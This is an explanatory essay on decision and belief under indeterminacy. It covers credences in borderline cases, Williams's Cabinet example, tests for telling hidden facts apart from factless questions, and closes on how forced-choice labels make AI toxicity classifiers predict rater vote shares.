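When a question has an answer, a single number is often enough to describe how strongly someone believes it. Suppose a fair coin has landed under a cup. A woman who hasn't looked should give credence 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails, and the two add up to 1 because she is sure that one of them is right. Now she looks at the man of 182 centimetres, who is tall on five of the nine admissible sharpenings and not tall on the other four. She might say "fifty-fifty" about whether he is tall, but here there is no hidden fact for her to discover.

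Timothy Williamson, Hartry Field, Stephen Schiffer and Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, would each give her different advice:

| | Belief that he is tall | Belief that he is not tall |
|---|---|---|
| Williamson | 5/9, if she thinks the nine starting heights equally likely | 4/9 |
| Field | 0 | 0 |
| Schiffer | about 0.5, in a special kind of partial belief | about 0.5, in the same special kind |
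| Williams | 1 on five sharpenings, 0 on four | 0 on five sharpenings, 1 on four |

### What speaks for each attitude, and what it costs

Williamson treats the question of whether the man is tall like the question of how the coin landed, because he thinks that "tall" has a boundary and she doesn't know where it is. On this view we need no separate account of how to act in borderline cases, since, as Williams notes in *Indeterminate Oughts*, whatever we know about acting under ordinary uncertainty would carry over to them. But the other things that go with uncertainty would carry over too. Someone who doesn't know how a coin landed can wonder about it, look for evidence and hope for heads. Doing the same about whether the man is tall seems out of place if she thinks there is nothing to find out, though an epistemicist will say that she is wrong to think so.

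Assigning credences to borderline cases also creates a problem when we combine them. Suppose Harry is a borderline case of "bald", "thin" and "nice", and that these traits are independent. If each gets credence 0.5, then by the rules of probability "he is bald, thin and nice" should get only 0.125. But MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, thinks we could reasonably believe the whole statement about as strongly as any of its parts.

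Moral words raise a different difficulty. Williamson's account requires the boundary of "permissible" to shift with tiny changes in usage, and Williams doubts that it does. If we met people who used the word as we do, to guide action and assign blame, but judged acts by different principles, we would think they disagreed with us about what is permissible, not that they meant something else by the word.

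Field believes it is misguided even to speculate about a question with no determinate answer. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* he admits that just declaring this would be "feeble", so he looks for a way in which degrees of belief differ between these questions and questions that have an answer. If someone is sure that a question has an answer, her degrees of belief in the two possible answers add up to 1, even if she has no hope of finding out which is right. If she is sure that it has none, they add up to 0. If she is 40 per cent sure that it has none, they add up to 0.6.

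These credences look strange as betting odds. Field keeps the law of excluded middle, so the woman is certain that the man is either tall or not tall. She would pay almost a pound for a ticket that pays a pound if he is either. But she would pay nothing for a ticket that pays only if he is tall, or for one that pays only if he is not.

Schiffer thinks that being torn over a borderline case is a different state from being uncertain and follows different rules. MacFarlane illustrates this with two coins. If someone is about to toss both, we should believe to degree 0.25 that the first will land heads and the second tails. But suppose the first is borderline shiny and the second borderline old, and we half-believe each of these claims. It doesn't seem irrational to also half-believe that the first is shiny *and* the second is old.

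Schiffer's rule for "and" gives this result because it sets our belief in the whole to the lower of our beliefs in the parts. But the rule goes wrong when the parts are connected. Suppose Tek is taller than Tim, and we believe to degree 0.5 that Tek is tall and to degree 0.4 that Tim is. We then also believe to degree 0.5 that Tek is not tall. So under the rule we have to believe "Tim is tall and Tek is not" to degree 0.4, as strongly as "both are tall", even though Tim is shorter than Tek.

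Mixed cases are harder still. John isn't sure how many hairs Frank has or how tall Mary is. On some of the possibilities that he takes seriously Frank is clearly bald or Mary clearly tall, and on others they are borderline. He therefore has some of each kind of belief. Schiffer requires the four amounts in each row to add up to 1:

| | Ordinary belief for | Ordinary belief against | Special belief for | Special belief against | Total |
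|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank is bald | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Mary is tall | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Frank is bald and Mary is tall | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.97 |

MacFarlane worked out the last row using the rules that Schiffer's examples suggest, and it falls short. He still finds the idea of two kinds of partial belief compelling, but nobody can apply it until it has working rules.

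On Williams's model the woman has a set of credences, one for each sharpening. Each sharpening fixes where "tall" begins, and the man's height then settles whether he is tall, so each credence that he is tall is 0 or 1. The model handles the case of Tek and Tim, because "Tim is tall and Tek is not" gets 0 on every sharpening. The credences can also be the same when a word is indeterminate. Suppose the made-up word "hails" is indeterminate between "heads" and "tails". If a coin has landed heads, it is indeterminate whether it has landed hails. But before anyone tosses a fair coin, "it will land hails" gets 0.5 on both sharpenings. The model's main weakness is that it doesn't yet include a rule for what she should do when the credences disagree.

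### A proof that leads to Field's zeros

It is surprisingly hard to avoid Field's two zeros, as Santorio and Williams (2022), in *Indeterminacy and Triviality*, show. They begin with a principle that looks harmless: anyone who is certain of a claim should also be certain that it is determinate. Otherwise she would bet on "he is tall" at any odds while suspecting that there is no fact about whether he is. Write T for "he is tall" and D for "it is determinate that he is tall". The proof is short:

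1. Suppose that the woman learns T and nothing else. She is then certain of T.
2. By the principle, she is then also certain of D.
3. So before she learned anything, her credence in D *given* T was 1.
4. If D is certain given T, then D is at least as credible as T.
5. If she knows that the man is a borderline case, her credence in D is 0. Her credence in T must therefore be 0 as well.

The same reasoning applies to "he is not tall". Schiffer's claim that the belief is of a special kind doesn't help, since the proof assumes very little about degrees of belief beyond an order from weakest to strongest. Weakening "certain" to "nearly certain" in the principle doesn't help much either, because the credence in T then has to be nearly 0.

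One can instead reject the first step. Perhaps nobody can learn that a man is tall without also learning that he is determinately tall. An epistemicist can easily explain this, because he defines "determinate" in terms of what people can know, and someone who finds out that a man is tall also finds out that this can be known. Other philosophers need a different explanation, and Andrew Bacon has argued that much of what we learn by looking and listening is itself vague. Alternatively, one can drop the principle, as Williams's model requires if we take the sharpenings one at a time, since any sharpening on which the man is tall gives T credence 1 and D credence 0.

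Santorio and Williams don't think the proof shows that Field is right. They point out that someone who thinks the future is open, and who may or may not catch a train this afternoon, should be unsure whether she will catch it rather than reject the idea altogether. Field's advice would require a forecaster who put the chance of a sea battle at 70 per cent, but thought it unsettled whether there would be one, to lower that figure to 0. That seems clearly wrong, even to someone who would accept 0 for "he is tall".

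So the right attitude may depend on why there is no fact. Barnes and Cameron, for example, hold that the future is indeterminate and that ordinary uncertainty is still the right attitude to it. Williams considers their view a more promising way to defend ordinary uncertainty about indeterminate matters than Williamson's, because theirs doesn't depend on boundaries that shift with use.

### Alpha and the Cabinet

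The choice of attitude matters most when money or a life depends on the question. Williams tests this choice with the Cabinet, an imaginary machine from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha goes in, and a person called Omega comes out. Alpha cares only about what happens to himself. Before he goes in, a broker offers him an investment that costs about 100 dollars now and will pay Omega thousands. This is a bargain if Alpha is going to be Omega, but if he isn't, he would rather spend the money on a last party.

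Williams counts Alpha's life up to the Cabinet as −100, the extra years as +100, the riches as +100 and the party as +10. The payoffs are then:

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

Suppose first that the Cabinet works by chance. Half the time Alpha passes through unharmed, and half the time the machine destroys him and builds someone else. Investing is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0 on average, and refusing is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so he should invest.

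He could do better if he knew the result beforehand, because he would then invest only if he was going to survive:

$$0.5\times 100+0.5\times(-90)=5$$

Without a test, he would invest. A reliable test changes that decision only in the half of cases where he won't survive, and then it saves him a party worth 10. Learning the answer first is therefore worth 5, and he should buy any reliable test that costs less than that.

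Now suppose that someone sets the dials so that it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega. Alpha may know where every particle in his body will go. No test could add anything, so he should pay nothing for one. He also has no chances to put at the head of the columns, and so no averages to compare. (Field's credences would be no help, since multiplying every payoff by 0 makes all the options equal.)

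Williams reaches his own advice by elimination. If Alpha refuses however much the broker offers, he is treating Omega as he would treat a stranger, as if it were settled that he won't survive. If he always accepts, he is acting as if it were settled that he will. He could also accept only when the prize is large enough, but Williams thinks this makes sense only if vagueness is a kind of ignorance or if truth comes in degrees. The remaining possibility is that Alpha has no fixed tendency, and that if we could rerun the morning many times, he would sometimes invest and sometimes refuse. The argument assumes that what matters in survival is being the same person, which Derek Parfit denied.

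This follows from the rule that an act is permissible if it is best on at least one sharpening. Investing is best if Alpha is Omega and refusing is best if he is not, so Alpha may do either. Williams adds that Alpha should choose at random, giving each act a probability equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is best.

The same rule predicts how people will judge a sorites series. Imagine 99 borderline patches running from red to orange, with 100 places where "red" might stop. Shown the 91st patch by itself, a person following the rule calls it red 9 times in 100. But someone who has already called the first 90 patches red has ruled out 90 of the 100 possible cut-offs, so her chance of calling the 91st red is 9 in 10. That matches the pressure people feel to go on giving the same answer. It fits less well with the fact that people who finally switch often go back and relabel the last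 few patches.

### Is an arbitrary choice binding?

Suppose that Alpha invests, and that the broker then returns and offers him half his money back if he agrees to cancel Omega's payment. The refund would buy a mediocre party worth 5. If Alpha is not Omega, he should accept. But accepting leaves him with +5 or −95, and refusing to invest would have left him with +10 or −90, so he is 5 worse off whether or not he is Omega.

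Williams therefore makes the first choice binding. By investing, Alpha rules out the sharpenings on which investing was a mistake, and from then on he must act on the others. We can read this as only a way of keeping his actions consistent, or as Alpha really making up his mind, on no grounds, that he will be Omega. Williams prefers the second reading but doesn't insist on it.

Williams applies the same idea to promises. A man remembers exactly what he said to Mary at a party about voting for her, but he was rather drunk and his words were ambiguous, so it is a borderline case of promising. He may decide either way, but if he decides that he promised, he also adopts a policy of treating similar words as a promise in future. Anyone who condemns his decision has to take a side on the same unsettled question. He may still feel uneasy, because he might just as easily have made the opposite decision,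 which would have been wrong by his present standards. Where one option is clearly permissible, a conscientious person will take it. For example, someone who has promised to bring a blue object, and has a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork, should bring the spoon.

The philosopher Adam Elga found a problem with choosing at random. Give Alpha a third option: he can take a few dollars, worth 1, and make the same decision five minutes later. He loses nothing by waiting and gains 1 whatever he then does. But if he knows that he will choose at random, the payoffs are:

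| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse now | +10 | −90 |
| Wait | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = +56 | 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94 |

Waiting is not best in either column, so the rule forbids it.

Alpha could plan now what he will do in five minutes, and "wait, then invest" would be worth 101 if he is Omega. But Williams points out that nobody can plan for everything that might come up during a delay. He prefers to reply that Alpha should expect to act rationally. On the sharpenings where Alpha is Omega, investing is rational, so he should be certain that he will invest, and waiting is worth 101. On the others, he should be certain that he will refuse, and waiting is worth −89. Waiting is then the best option in both columns.

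This gives the right result, but Alpha has to be certain about a choice that he knows has an even chance of going either way. It also doesn't cover coin tosses. If the broker pays him the same bonus to let a coin decide, the figures are 56 and −94 again, but no future decision of Alpha's can change them. So he may wait and choose at random but may not toss a coin, although the outcomes and their chances are the same. Williams accepts this and calls it "both intriguing and puzzling". It is hard to see why Alpha should care whether he chooses at random or tosses a coin.

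Sarah Moss rejects the binding rule in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy* (2015). She holds that what it is rational to do now depends only on one's present state of mind. Alpha's investment therefore matters only if it has left him with some belief or intention, and if it hasn't, he may accept the refund. This seems right for a man who has forgotten why he invested, or who finds that someone else signed the contract for him. But it also means that Alpha can make two choices, each rational at the time, and end up with a guaranteed loss. Williams's view is better for anyone who has to keep giving the same answer over time, though Moss's suits people who can change their minds freely.

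### Investigate or stipulate

If an answer exists but is hidden, there are two sensible things to do: look for it, as long as the search costs less than the answer is worth, or hedge. Williams describes a patient who may be alive or dead, and a choice between excellent but expensive treatment, mediocre but cheap treatment, and none. Here are some made-up values, which allow for what the money could do for other patients:

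| | Alive | Dead | Average at even chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent treatment | 60 | −40 | 10 |
| Mediocre treatment | 50 | −10 | 20 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the doctors don't know whether the patient is alive, the mediocre treatment is the best bet. A quick test first would be better still, and worth up to 10. But if they know everything about the patient's body and it is indeterminate whether he is alive, a test is useless. Williams's rule also forbids the mediocre treatment, which isn't best on any sharpening, so the doctors must choose between full treatment and none.

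The point about the test is more convincing than the ban on compromise. Many people will think middling care is a reasonable response to a patient midway between life and death. Someone who thinks that truth comes in degrees can agree with them, and Williams considers this view the most promising of the approaches that give up classical logic. Even on his view, the doctors don't have to make the same arbitrary choice every night. The hospital can set a rule for which conditions count as death when deciding treatment. Because the rule is a decision rather than a discovery, nobody should expect more research to confirm it, but people can still judge whether it is clear, fair and easy to apply.

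An epistemicist would reject several parts of this because he thinks that Alpha either survives or doesn't, even in the second Cabinet. On his view, Alpha should estimate the chance of survival and invest if it is better than one in ten. Knowing the answer would still be worth 5 at even chances, but nobody can find it out. The doctors may hedge, but whatever they or Alpha choose, one choice was in fact right. He also thinks that an official definition of death replaces the old question without answering it. In practice, he would still agree that more measurement is pointless and that a rule with a number in it may be useful.

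Both sides can accept that stipulation works only when a question matters because of some rule or agreement, such as a contract that promises a "safe" water pipe. The parties can say what they will count as safe, ideally before anyone lays the pipe. Stipulation doesn't help when someone cares about the thing itself. A man who is unhappy about being borderline bald won't feel better if we redefine "bald", and no ruling about the word "same" would give Alpha what he wants from the Cabinet.

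## Tests for sorting a question, tried on the five cases

Advice to investigate hidden facts, and to stipulate an answer where there are none, helps only people who can tell which kind of question they have. One possible sign comes from Michael Dummett, who once proposed that a realist about a subject is someone who holds that every statement about it is determinately either true or false. Wright, in *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, objects that this fails for vague words. Most people would not say that every statement about who is tall is true or false, but they can still think that a man of two metres is tall whatever anyone thinks.

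The six tests below are more specific. Each works well on some questions and misleads on others, and each relies on a view that some philosophers reject.

### Full knowledge

One test is whether the question would stay open for someone who knew all the other facts. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a club that stops meeting. Some years later, a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. Suppose no rule or law settles whether this is the same club or a new one exactly like it. Parfit thinks that someone who knew who met, when, and what they did would know everything there is to know, although she couldn't say whether it was the same club. He calls such a question "empty" because its possible answers are only different descriptions of the same events.

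An empty question may still have an answer. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit gives the example of some trees growing together on a hill. Someone who learns that the trees make up a copse learns something about the word "copse" but nothing more about the trees. The question "Is there a copse on the hill?" is therefore empty in his sense, even though the answer is yes. To find questions with no answer, we have to imagine someone who knows all the other facts and also understands the words. She could answer the question about the copse but not the one about the club.

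It is easy to overlook a relevant fact and conclude that only a choice of words remains. Suppose we see something strange happen to an unknown animal and ask whether it has survived or a new one has taken its place. Parfit points out that the answer may depend on whether the process is part of this kind of animal's natural development. Even if we know every detail of the process, we might have to study other animals to find that out.

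The test also assumes that we know what sorts of fact there are. Parfit thinks that a person's existence, like a club's, consists in other facts, which for a person are facts about a body and a series of experiences. If people had immaterial souls, someone could know all those facts about Alpha and Omega and still not know whether Alpha had survived the Cabinet.

Parfit treats the claim that souls exist as meaningful, and he describes evidence that might have supported it. In his example, a Japanese woman remembers being a Celtic warrior and burying a bracelet beside a certain megalith. Archaeologists dig up the bracelet, and most other people turn out to have similar memories that prove accurate. There is no such evidence, so he rejects souls for the same reason he rejects unicorns.

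### A well-placed observer

One test is whether someone in the right place could have found out the answer. Most people would apply this test to the burned census and answer that anyone could have read the page before it burned. According to Moretti's *Dummett and the Problem of the Vanishing Past*, Dummett eventually based an account of truth on this test. On this account, a statement about an observable event is true if and only if an observer suitably placed in space and time would have observed the event.

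Dummett had good reason to write "would have observed" and not "can now verify", because an observer could have seen some things that nobody can now verify. Euler proved that anyone who crosses all the bridges of Königsberg must cross at least one of them twice. Suppose an observer at each bridge goes home as soon as a certain walker has crossed it, and none of them notes the time. Their reports show that he crossed every bridge, so he must have crossed at least one twice. Nobody saw him do it or can now say which bridge it was, but an observer who had stayed there would have seen him cross it again.

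Dummett also hoped to avoid saying that events drop out of the past when their traces disappear, but Moretti argues that he failed. A man comes home to find his parrot dead and its feathers in the cat's claws, which is good evidence of what he would have seen if he had been there. Once he has cleaned up and everyone has forgotten, that evidence is gone. Dummett himself called it "a realist assumption" that there must still be a definite truth about what an observer would have seen. So the test finds a fact about the census only if we already assume that the past is definite, the same circularity we met with the imaginary reader of 1900.

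Sometimes looking changes the answer. Wright mentions chameleons that change colour under the conditions that would normally be best for seeing their colour. "Nobody was in the barn at midnight" is a simpler example, since any observer in the barn would have made it false. *Antirealism and the Conditional Fallacy* (2014) examines a family of arguments that use this problem against defining truth as what suitably informed enquirers would believe. The arguments are meant to show that such a definition has absurd consequences, such as that a rational enquirer necessarily exists.

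In other cases there is nothing to observe. One of Dummett's best-known examples is a man who died without ever having faced danger. Someone who watched his whole life might still not know whether he was brave. A realist can say that he either was or wasn't, because, as *A guide to reading "The Reality of the Past"* explains the position, a lack of evidence does not imply a lack of truth. Others will ask what his bravery could have consisted in.

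### Banning the word

One test is whether the dispute vanishes when nobody may use the contested word. The philosopher William James described a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the tree between them. James said that the man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to one side, then behind it and then to the other side.

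In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers recommends banning the disputed word and checking whether the two sides can still find something to disagree about that is part of the original dispute. This doesn't require anyone to define the word. People arguing about whether a man is a murderer can still argue about whether he used the knife. But if people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet already agree about its size, orbit and neighbours, they may have nothing left to disagree about.

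The method assumes that the rest of the language can express whatever is really in dispute. Chalmers imagines a language whose only moral word is "good". If its speakers ban that word, they can no longer state their moral disagreements, but they still have them. He thinks English has this problem only with a few very basic concepts.

A verbal dispute can also have a right answer. Chalmers notes that if epistemicism is true, two people may agree about a man's exact height and still argue about whether he is tall. Their dispute would be verbal, but one of them would be right, because "tall" would have an exact boundary. A dispute can be pointless without being verbal. For example, the number of odd digits among the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits of pi is either odd or even, although it doesn't matter which.

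### Trying other readings

A supervaluationist would sort questions by whether the answer changes across readings that fit people's usage equally well. This test suits David Lewis's example of the outback. Alice Springs is in the outback on every reasonable reading and Sydney on none, but a farm between them may be in it on some readings and outside it on others.

The test also works on claims from earlier physics. Suppose someone in 1500 said that a certain rock on the Moon was heavier than a certain rock on Earth. The Moon rock had a mass of three kilograms and the Earth rock had a mass of one kilogram. Gravity on the Moon is about a sixth as strong as on Earth, so the Moon rock weighed about half as much as the Earth rock. The speaker was right if "heavier" meant "of greater mass" and wrong if it meant "of greater weight". If his usage fits both readings equally well, there may be no fact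 about whether he was right.

An epistemicist won't accept that last "if", because he thinks that usage always picks out one reading.

This test can only detect unsettled meaning, so it would miss an open future. Someone using it can also easily confuse readings that fit our usage with readings that fit our axioms. The nonstandard models of arithmetic satisfy the axioms, but few people think they fit what we mean by "number".

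### Looking for a mistake

One test is whether, when two people disagree, at least one of them must have done something wrong. Wright compares forming a belief to taking a photograph. If two photographs of one scene conflict, something must have been wrong with a camera or with how someone used it. He says that a subject has *cognitive command* if we can know in advance that any difference of opinion about it will involve "something which may properly be regarded as a cognitive shortcoming". This seems to be true of whether the snails that people eat in France also live in Scotland, but not of whether they are delicious.

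Wright makes exceptions for vagueness in the disputed statement, vagueness in the standards for accepting it, and differences in how much evidence people require. He needs these exceptions because two careful people can disagree about whether the man of 1.8 metres is tall, even though "tall" is often used to state plain facts. But the exceptions also mean that his test can't sort borderline cases.

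There is a more serious difficulty. Wright (1994), in *Realism, Pure and Simple?*, lists among Timothy Williamson's criticisms the charge that cognitive command is open to trivialisation. Wright later set out an argument of this kind himself, which he calls the Simple Deduction. Applied to the snails, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that Ann thinks snails are delicious, Ben thinks they are not, and neither has made a mistake.
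2. If snails are delicious, Ben has made a mistake. But we supposed that he hasn't, so snails are not delicious.
3. If snails are not delicious, Ann has made a mistake. But we supposed that she hasn't either.
4. So it is not true that neither has made a mistake.

This seems to show that somebody is wrong in every disagreement, including disagreements about food. Wright accepts all four steps but denies that they prove one side *has* made a mistake. To reach that conclusion from step 4, we have to cancel a double negation. He rejects that move for matters of taste because he thinks nothing there can be true unless someone could tell that it is. Someone who reasons classically accepts the move, so they will find a mistake in every dispute and can't use the test to pick out questions of fact.

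Wright's reply has persuaded few people. He wrote in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism and Faultless Disagreement* (Wright 2021) that most theorists had come to reject faultless disagreement as incoherent. *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers* (Davis 2015) defends a position that Wright once held and later gave up. The position is that two people can have all the relevant information, use the same standards and reason without fault, yet disagree about something on which only one of them is right. If that can happen, a blameless disagreement doesn't show that there is no fact of the matter.

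### Settling it by decree

One test is whether an answer announced by someone with authority could be false. The members of Parfit's club can decide to call it the same club. They already know what happened, so they are only choosing a description. *The Identity of Animals and People* (Broadview Press, 2011) adds that their choice would be arbitrary. If Congress declared that the Kansas enumerator wrote a 7, it would be making a claim about what happened, and the claim would probably be false.

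But nobody could prove Congress wrong, and the test misleads most often in this way, because an error that nobody can expose looks very much like a harmless choice. Here a decree is "harmless" if it can't be false, even if people suffer because of it. Chalmers points out that what counts as "torture" may be partly a question about a word, yet the community's verdict can seriously affect how people regard an act.

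Some decrees are also better than others, even if none of them is true. Parfit imagines that surgeons divide his brain and put each half in a different body, so that two people wake up remembering his life. In *The Indeterminacy of Identity* (Parfit 1993), he says there is no true answer to whether he is either of them. He adds that if we want to refine our concept of a person so that it gives an answer, the best one is that he is neither. Picking one of the two would be arbitrary, and saying he is both would distort the concept. He also warns that people who still think identity is what matters would take this answer to mean that division is as bad as death.

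### The five cases

The table gives the most natural result of each test, with the main dispute where there is one.

| Test | Kansas census entry | Man of 1.8 metres | Sea battle, asked on Monday | Continuum hypothesis | "Heavier than" before Newton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | closed, if the facts of 1890 count | stays open | open on Monday's facts, closed on Tuesday's | open, unless there are further facts about sets | depends on which facts fix meaning |
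| Observer | yes, by reading the page | no, even standing next to him | not until Tuesday | there is nothing to observe | perhaps not, even after hearing every use |
| Banned word | dispute remains | dispute vanishes | dispute remains | hard to state without "set" | no use, because the phrase is the subject |
| Other readings | same answer | answer changes | same answer | changes, if "set" has several good readings | changes, if both readings fit |
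| Mistake | yes | exempt | one side will prove wrong, perhaps blamelessly | perhaps nobody | perhaps nobody |
| Decree | could be false | harmless | could be false | disputed | harmless, if both readings fit |

For the census entry, all six tests indicate a hidden fact. Only someone who shares Łukasiewicz's doubts about the past, and so counts only present facts, would disagree.

For the man of 1.8 metres, five tests suggest that there is no fact, and Wright's does not apply. The five tests are not independent, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. An epistemicist agrees that measuring the man won't help, that a bystander can't tell and that the dispute is about a word. He disagrees only about the other readings and the decree.

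The sea battle divides the tests differently. Banning words and trying other readings both show that the problem isn't in the language, but they can't show whether the answer is hidden or not yet settled. The test of full knowledge raises that issue directly, and the result depends on whether Tuesday's facts are already among the facts. (An admiral could settle the matter by decree, but he would do it by causing a battle, not by choosing a description.)

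For the continuum hypothesis, the results of the tests mostly depend on the view of sets we start with. If sets are a definite reality, as Gödel thought, someone who knew only about numbers and proofs would be missing something, and a decree that settled the hypothesis could be false. If there are many universes of sets, as Hamkins thinks, she would be missing nothing. The test of whether anyone would be making a mistake seems more neutral, but Clarke-Doane's argument shows that it would also count against there being a fact about the axiom of choice. Goldbach's conjecture is easier to sort, because if it were false, a finite calculation could show that anyone who decreed it true was wrong.

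Banning the phrase is a problem in the "heavier than" case because the phrase is what the historian is studying. Chalmers allows for this, since in history and linguistics people may want to know how a word is used. Whether full knowledge would settle the question depends on whether Quine was right that the physical facts are the only facts that bear on it.

### How fast is the solar system really moving?

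How we sort a question can depend on which theory we accept, even if the evidence stays the same. Isaac Newton believed in *absolute space*, a space that exists independently of anything in it. If he was right, every body has a definite velocity through that space, as well as a velocity relative to the Earth or the Sun.

But Newton's laws connect forces with acceleration, not with velocity. Suppose that everything in the universe were moving faster by the same amount *u* in the same direction. A body's position *x* at time *t* would become *x*′, but its acceleration would not change:

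$$x'=x+ut,\qquad \frac{d^2x'}{dt^2}=\frac{d^2x}{dt^2}$$

All the distances between bodies would be the same too, so no measurement could reveal the difference. Newton knew this, and in the *Principia* he adopted the hypothesis that the centre of "the system of the world" is at rest. In his theory this is a claim about a hidden fact, and it might be false, since the centre could be moving at any speed.

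We can drop absolute space and keep Newton's laws. Acceleration still doesn't depend on a choice of reference point, as when water in a spinning bucket visibly climbs the sides. But velocity is then always relative to something, so there is no fact about how fast the solar system is "really" moving. Treating its centre as at rest is a harmless choice that simplifies the calculations.

The observer test can't distinguish the two theories, because nobody could measure an absolute velocity in either case. Imagining full knowledge doesn't help on its own, since a person who knew every distance at every moment would be missing something only if Newton was right about space. The best reason for dropping absolute space is that physics works just as well without it. Parfit rejects souls for a similar reason, without having to claim that whatever we can't observe doesn't exist. But verdicts of this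 kind depend on the theories behind them. If physicists found a good use for absolute space, as Bell thought they might for Lorentz's absolute simultaneity, we would again have to take seriously the idea that objects have absolute velocities we can't measure.

### Did most of the lost regiment desert?

Many real questions are partly about hidden facts and partly about what words mean. Suppose a regiment of 600 men marched into the mountains one winter and never came back as a unit, and its records are lost. Did most of the men desert?

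If we ban the word "desert", plenty is left to ask. Who left, and when? Did anyone order them to go? Did they mean to come back? These questions are about what happened, and a diary or a bundle of letters might answer some of them. (Not necessarily all. A man who walked off in the night may not have made up his mind whether he was coming back.)

The answer also depends on what counts as desertion. Some men may have gone to look for food, meaning to return, and then gone home when they heard that the regiment had been defeated. Others may have followed a sergeant they wrongly thought had orders. We could know everything about these men and still not know whether to call them deserters. A definition in the army's code would settle whether they were deserters under that code, just as a rule about reconvening would have settled the question about Parfit's club.

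How much the word matters depends on the hidden facts. More than 300 men must have deserted for the answer to be yes. Here are three things that a complete record might show:

| Clear deserters | Doubtful cases | Clearly not deserters | Did most desert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 100 | 160 | yes, even if we count none of the doubtful cases |
| 90 | 150 | 360 | no, even if we count all of them |
| 220 | 200 | 180 | it depends on how we count them |

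The historian should therefore find out what she can about the men before arguing about the definition, because the doubtful cases may turn out not to matter.

In the meantime, she can keep the two kinds of doubt separate. She could, for example, report a 20 per cent chance that most of them deserted, a 50 per cent chance that they did not and a 30 per cent chance that it depends on the definition. If she split the 30 per cent evenly between the other two and reported a 35 per cent chance that most of them deserted, her readers couldn't tell that better records might leave the question without an answer.

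If two historians disagree both about how many men walked away from this regiment and about whether to count the foragers, Chalmers would call their argument *partly verbal*. They can make progress by settling the first disagreement, and may then find that the second no longer affects the answer. If it still does, they can publish both counts. A pension board that has to decide which families to pay can't do that, so it needs a rule about foragers, and it should say openly that it made one.

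### A sorting procedure

No single test is reliable enough to use alone, but an order of work follows from their strengths and weaknesses:

1. Make sure that there is one question. Separate any different senses of the words, and check that whatever the question takes for granted is true.
2. Ban the contested word and write down the questions that remain. If the word itself is the subject, as it is for a translator, skip this step.
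3. For each remaining question, say what would count as evidence and who could have had it. If someone could have found the answer, treat the question as determinate, and record whether people lack the answer because it is too much trouble to collect or because the evidence has gone. If nobody ever could have, don't conclude yet that there is no fact.
4. Put the word back, and suppose that you knew all those answers. Does the original question get the same answer on every reasonable reading of the word? If so, investigate as far as the answer is worth the cost. If not, give the answer on each reading, and stipulate one only if somebody needs a ruling.
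5. If the words are exact and you still suspect that there is no fact, find the theory that implies this and include it in the verdict. "There is no fact about the solar system's velocity if there is no absolute space" is a better answer than "There is no fact".

Sometimes these steps don't settle which kind of question we have. Wright calls this a quandary, and he thinks quandaries arise with some precise mathematical questions as well as with vague words. The honest report is then "I don't know whether this has an answer". Someone who tentatively takes a side has not clearly made a mistake, so we have no reason to mark her wrong.

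We still have to act, and some actions make sense whichever kind of question it is. Keeping the evidence usually takes little effort, and it matters a great deal if there turns out to be a fact. A small investigation takes little time, even if there is nothing to find. If a ruling can't wait, it should be easy to reverse, and whoever makes it should label it as a ruling so that nobody later mistakes it for a discovery.

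The procedure won't sort every question clearly. Parfit admits that he doesn't know how to deal with borderline cases of borderline cases, and for some words it will be unclear whether the reasonable readings conflict. But people can often proceed without knowing which kind of question they face. Mathematicians who don't know whether the continuum hypothesis has a truth value can still prove theorems that depend on it, as long as they say which ones do.

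## Overseeing AI as if a factless question had an answer

A historian can report that the answer about the lost regiment depends on how we count the foragers, but people who label data for AI systems often have no way to report that an answer depends on a choice like this. The *overseer*, the person or system that grades an AI's answers, usually has to pick exactly one label for each item, which researchers call *forced choice*. Developers then train or test a model on those labels, with no record of which items were borderline.

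Suppose a website wants a model that spots toxic replies, and one reply reads "That was a stupid thing to say". Of 100 raters, 70 call it toxic and 30 do not. Assume the reply is a borderline case, so that nothing makes either label correct. The developer counts "toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and trains the model to give the number with the smallest average squared error against the individual labels. This is the Brier score with votes in place of events, so training pushes the model towards the share of "toxic" votes, 0.7. That answer has an average error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a model that answers 0.5 to convey that the reply is borderline, and 0.70 for one that follows Field's advice and answers 0.

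Now suppose a moderator wants to know whether one person is behind two abusive accounts. The login records are gone, but in 70 per cent of past cases with similar evidence, one person turned out to be running both. A model trained on how those cases turned out will also answer 0.7. This time the number reports the strength of the evidence about a hidden fact, and if the records turned up, it should move close to 0 or 1. Nothing more that anyone could learn about the reply would do that to the other 0.7, because it is a forecast of how raters vote. It may be an excellent forecast. But someone who reads it as "a 70 per cent chance that the reply is toxic" has mistaken a fact about raters for a fact about the reply. (An epistemicist would partly defend that reading. If usage fixes a hidden boundary for "toxic", the votes are some evidence about where it lies.)

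A forecast of raters' judgments also depends on who the raters are. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Suppose that 80 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another would call our reply toxic. If the developer recruits equal numbers from each, the model learns to output 0.7. If only a quarter of the raters come from the first group, it learns to output 0.65, although nobody has learned anything new about the reply.

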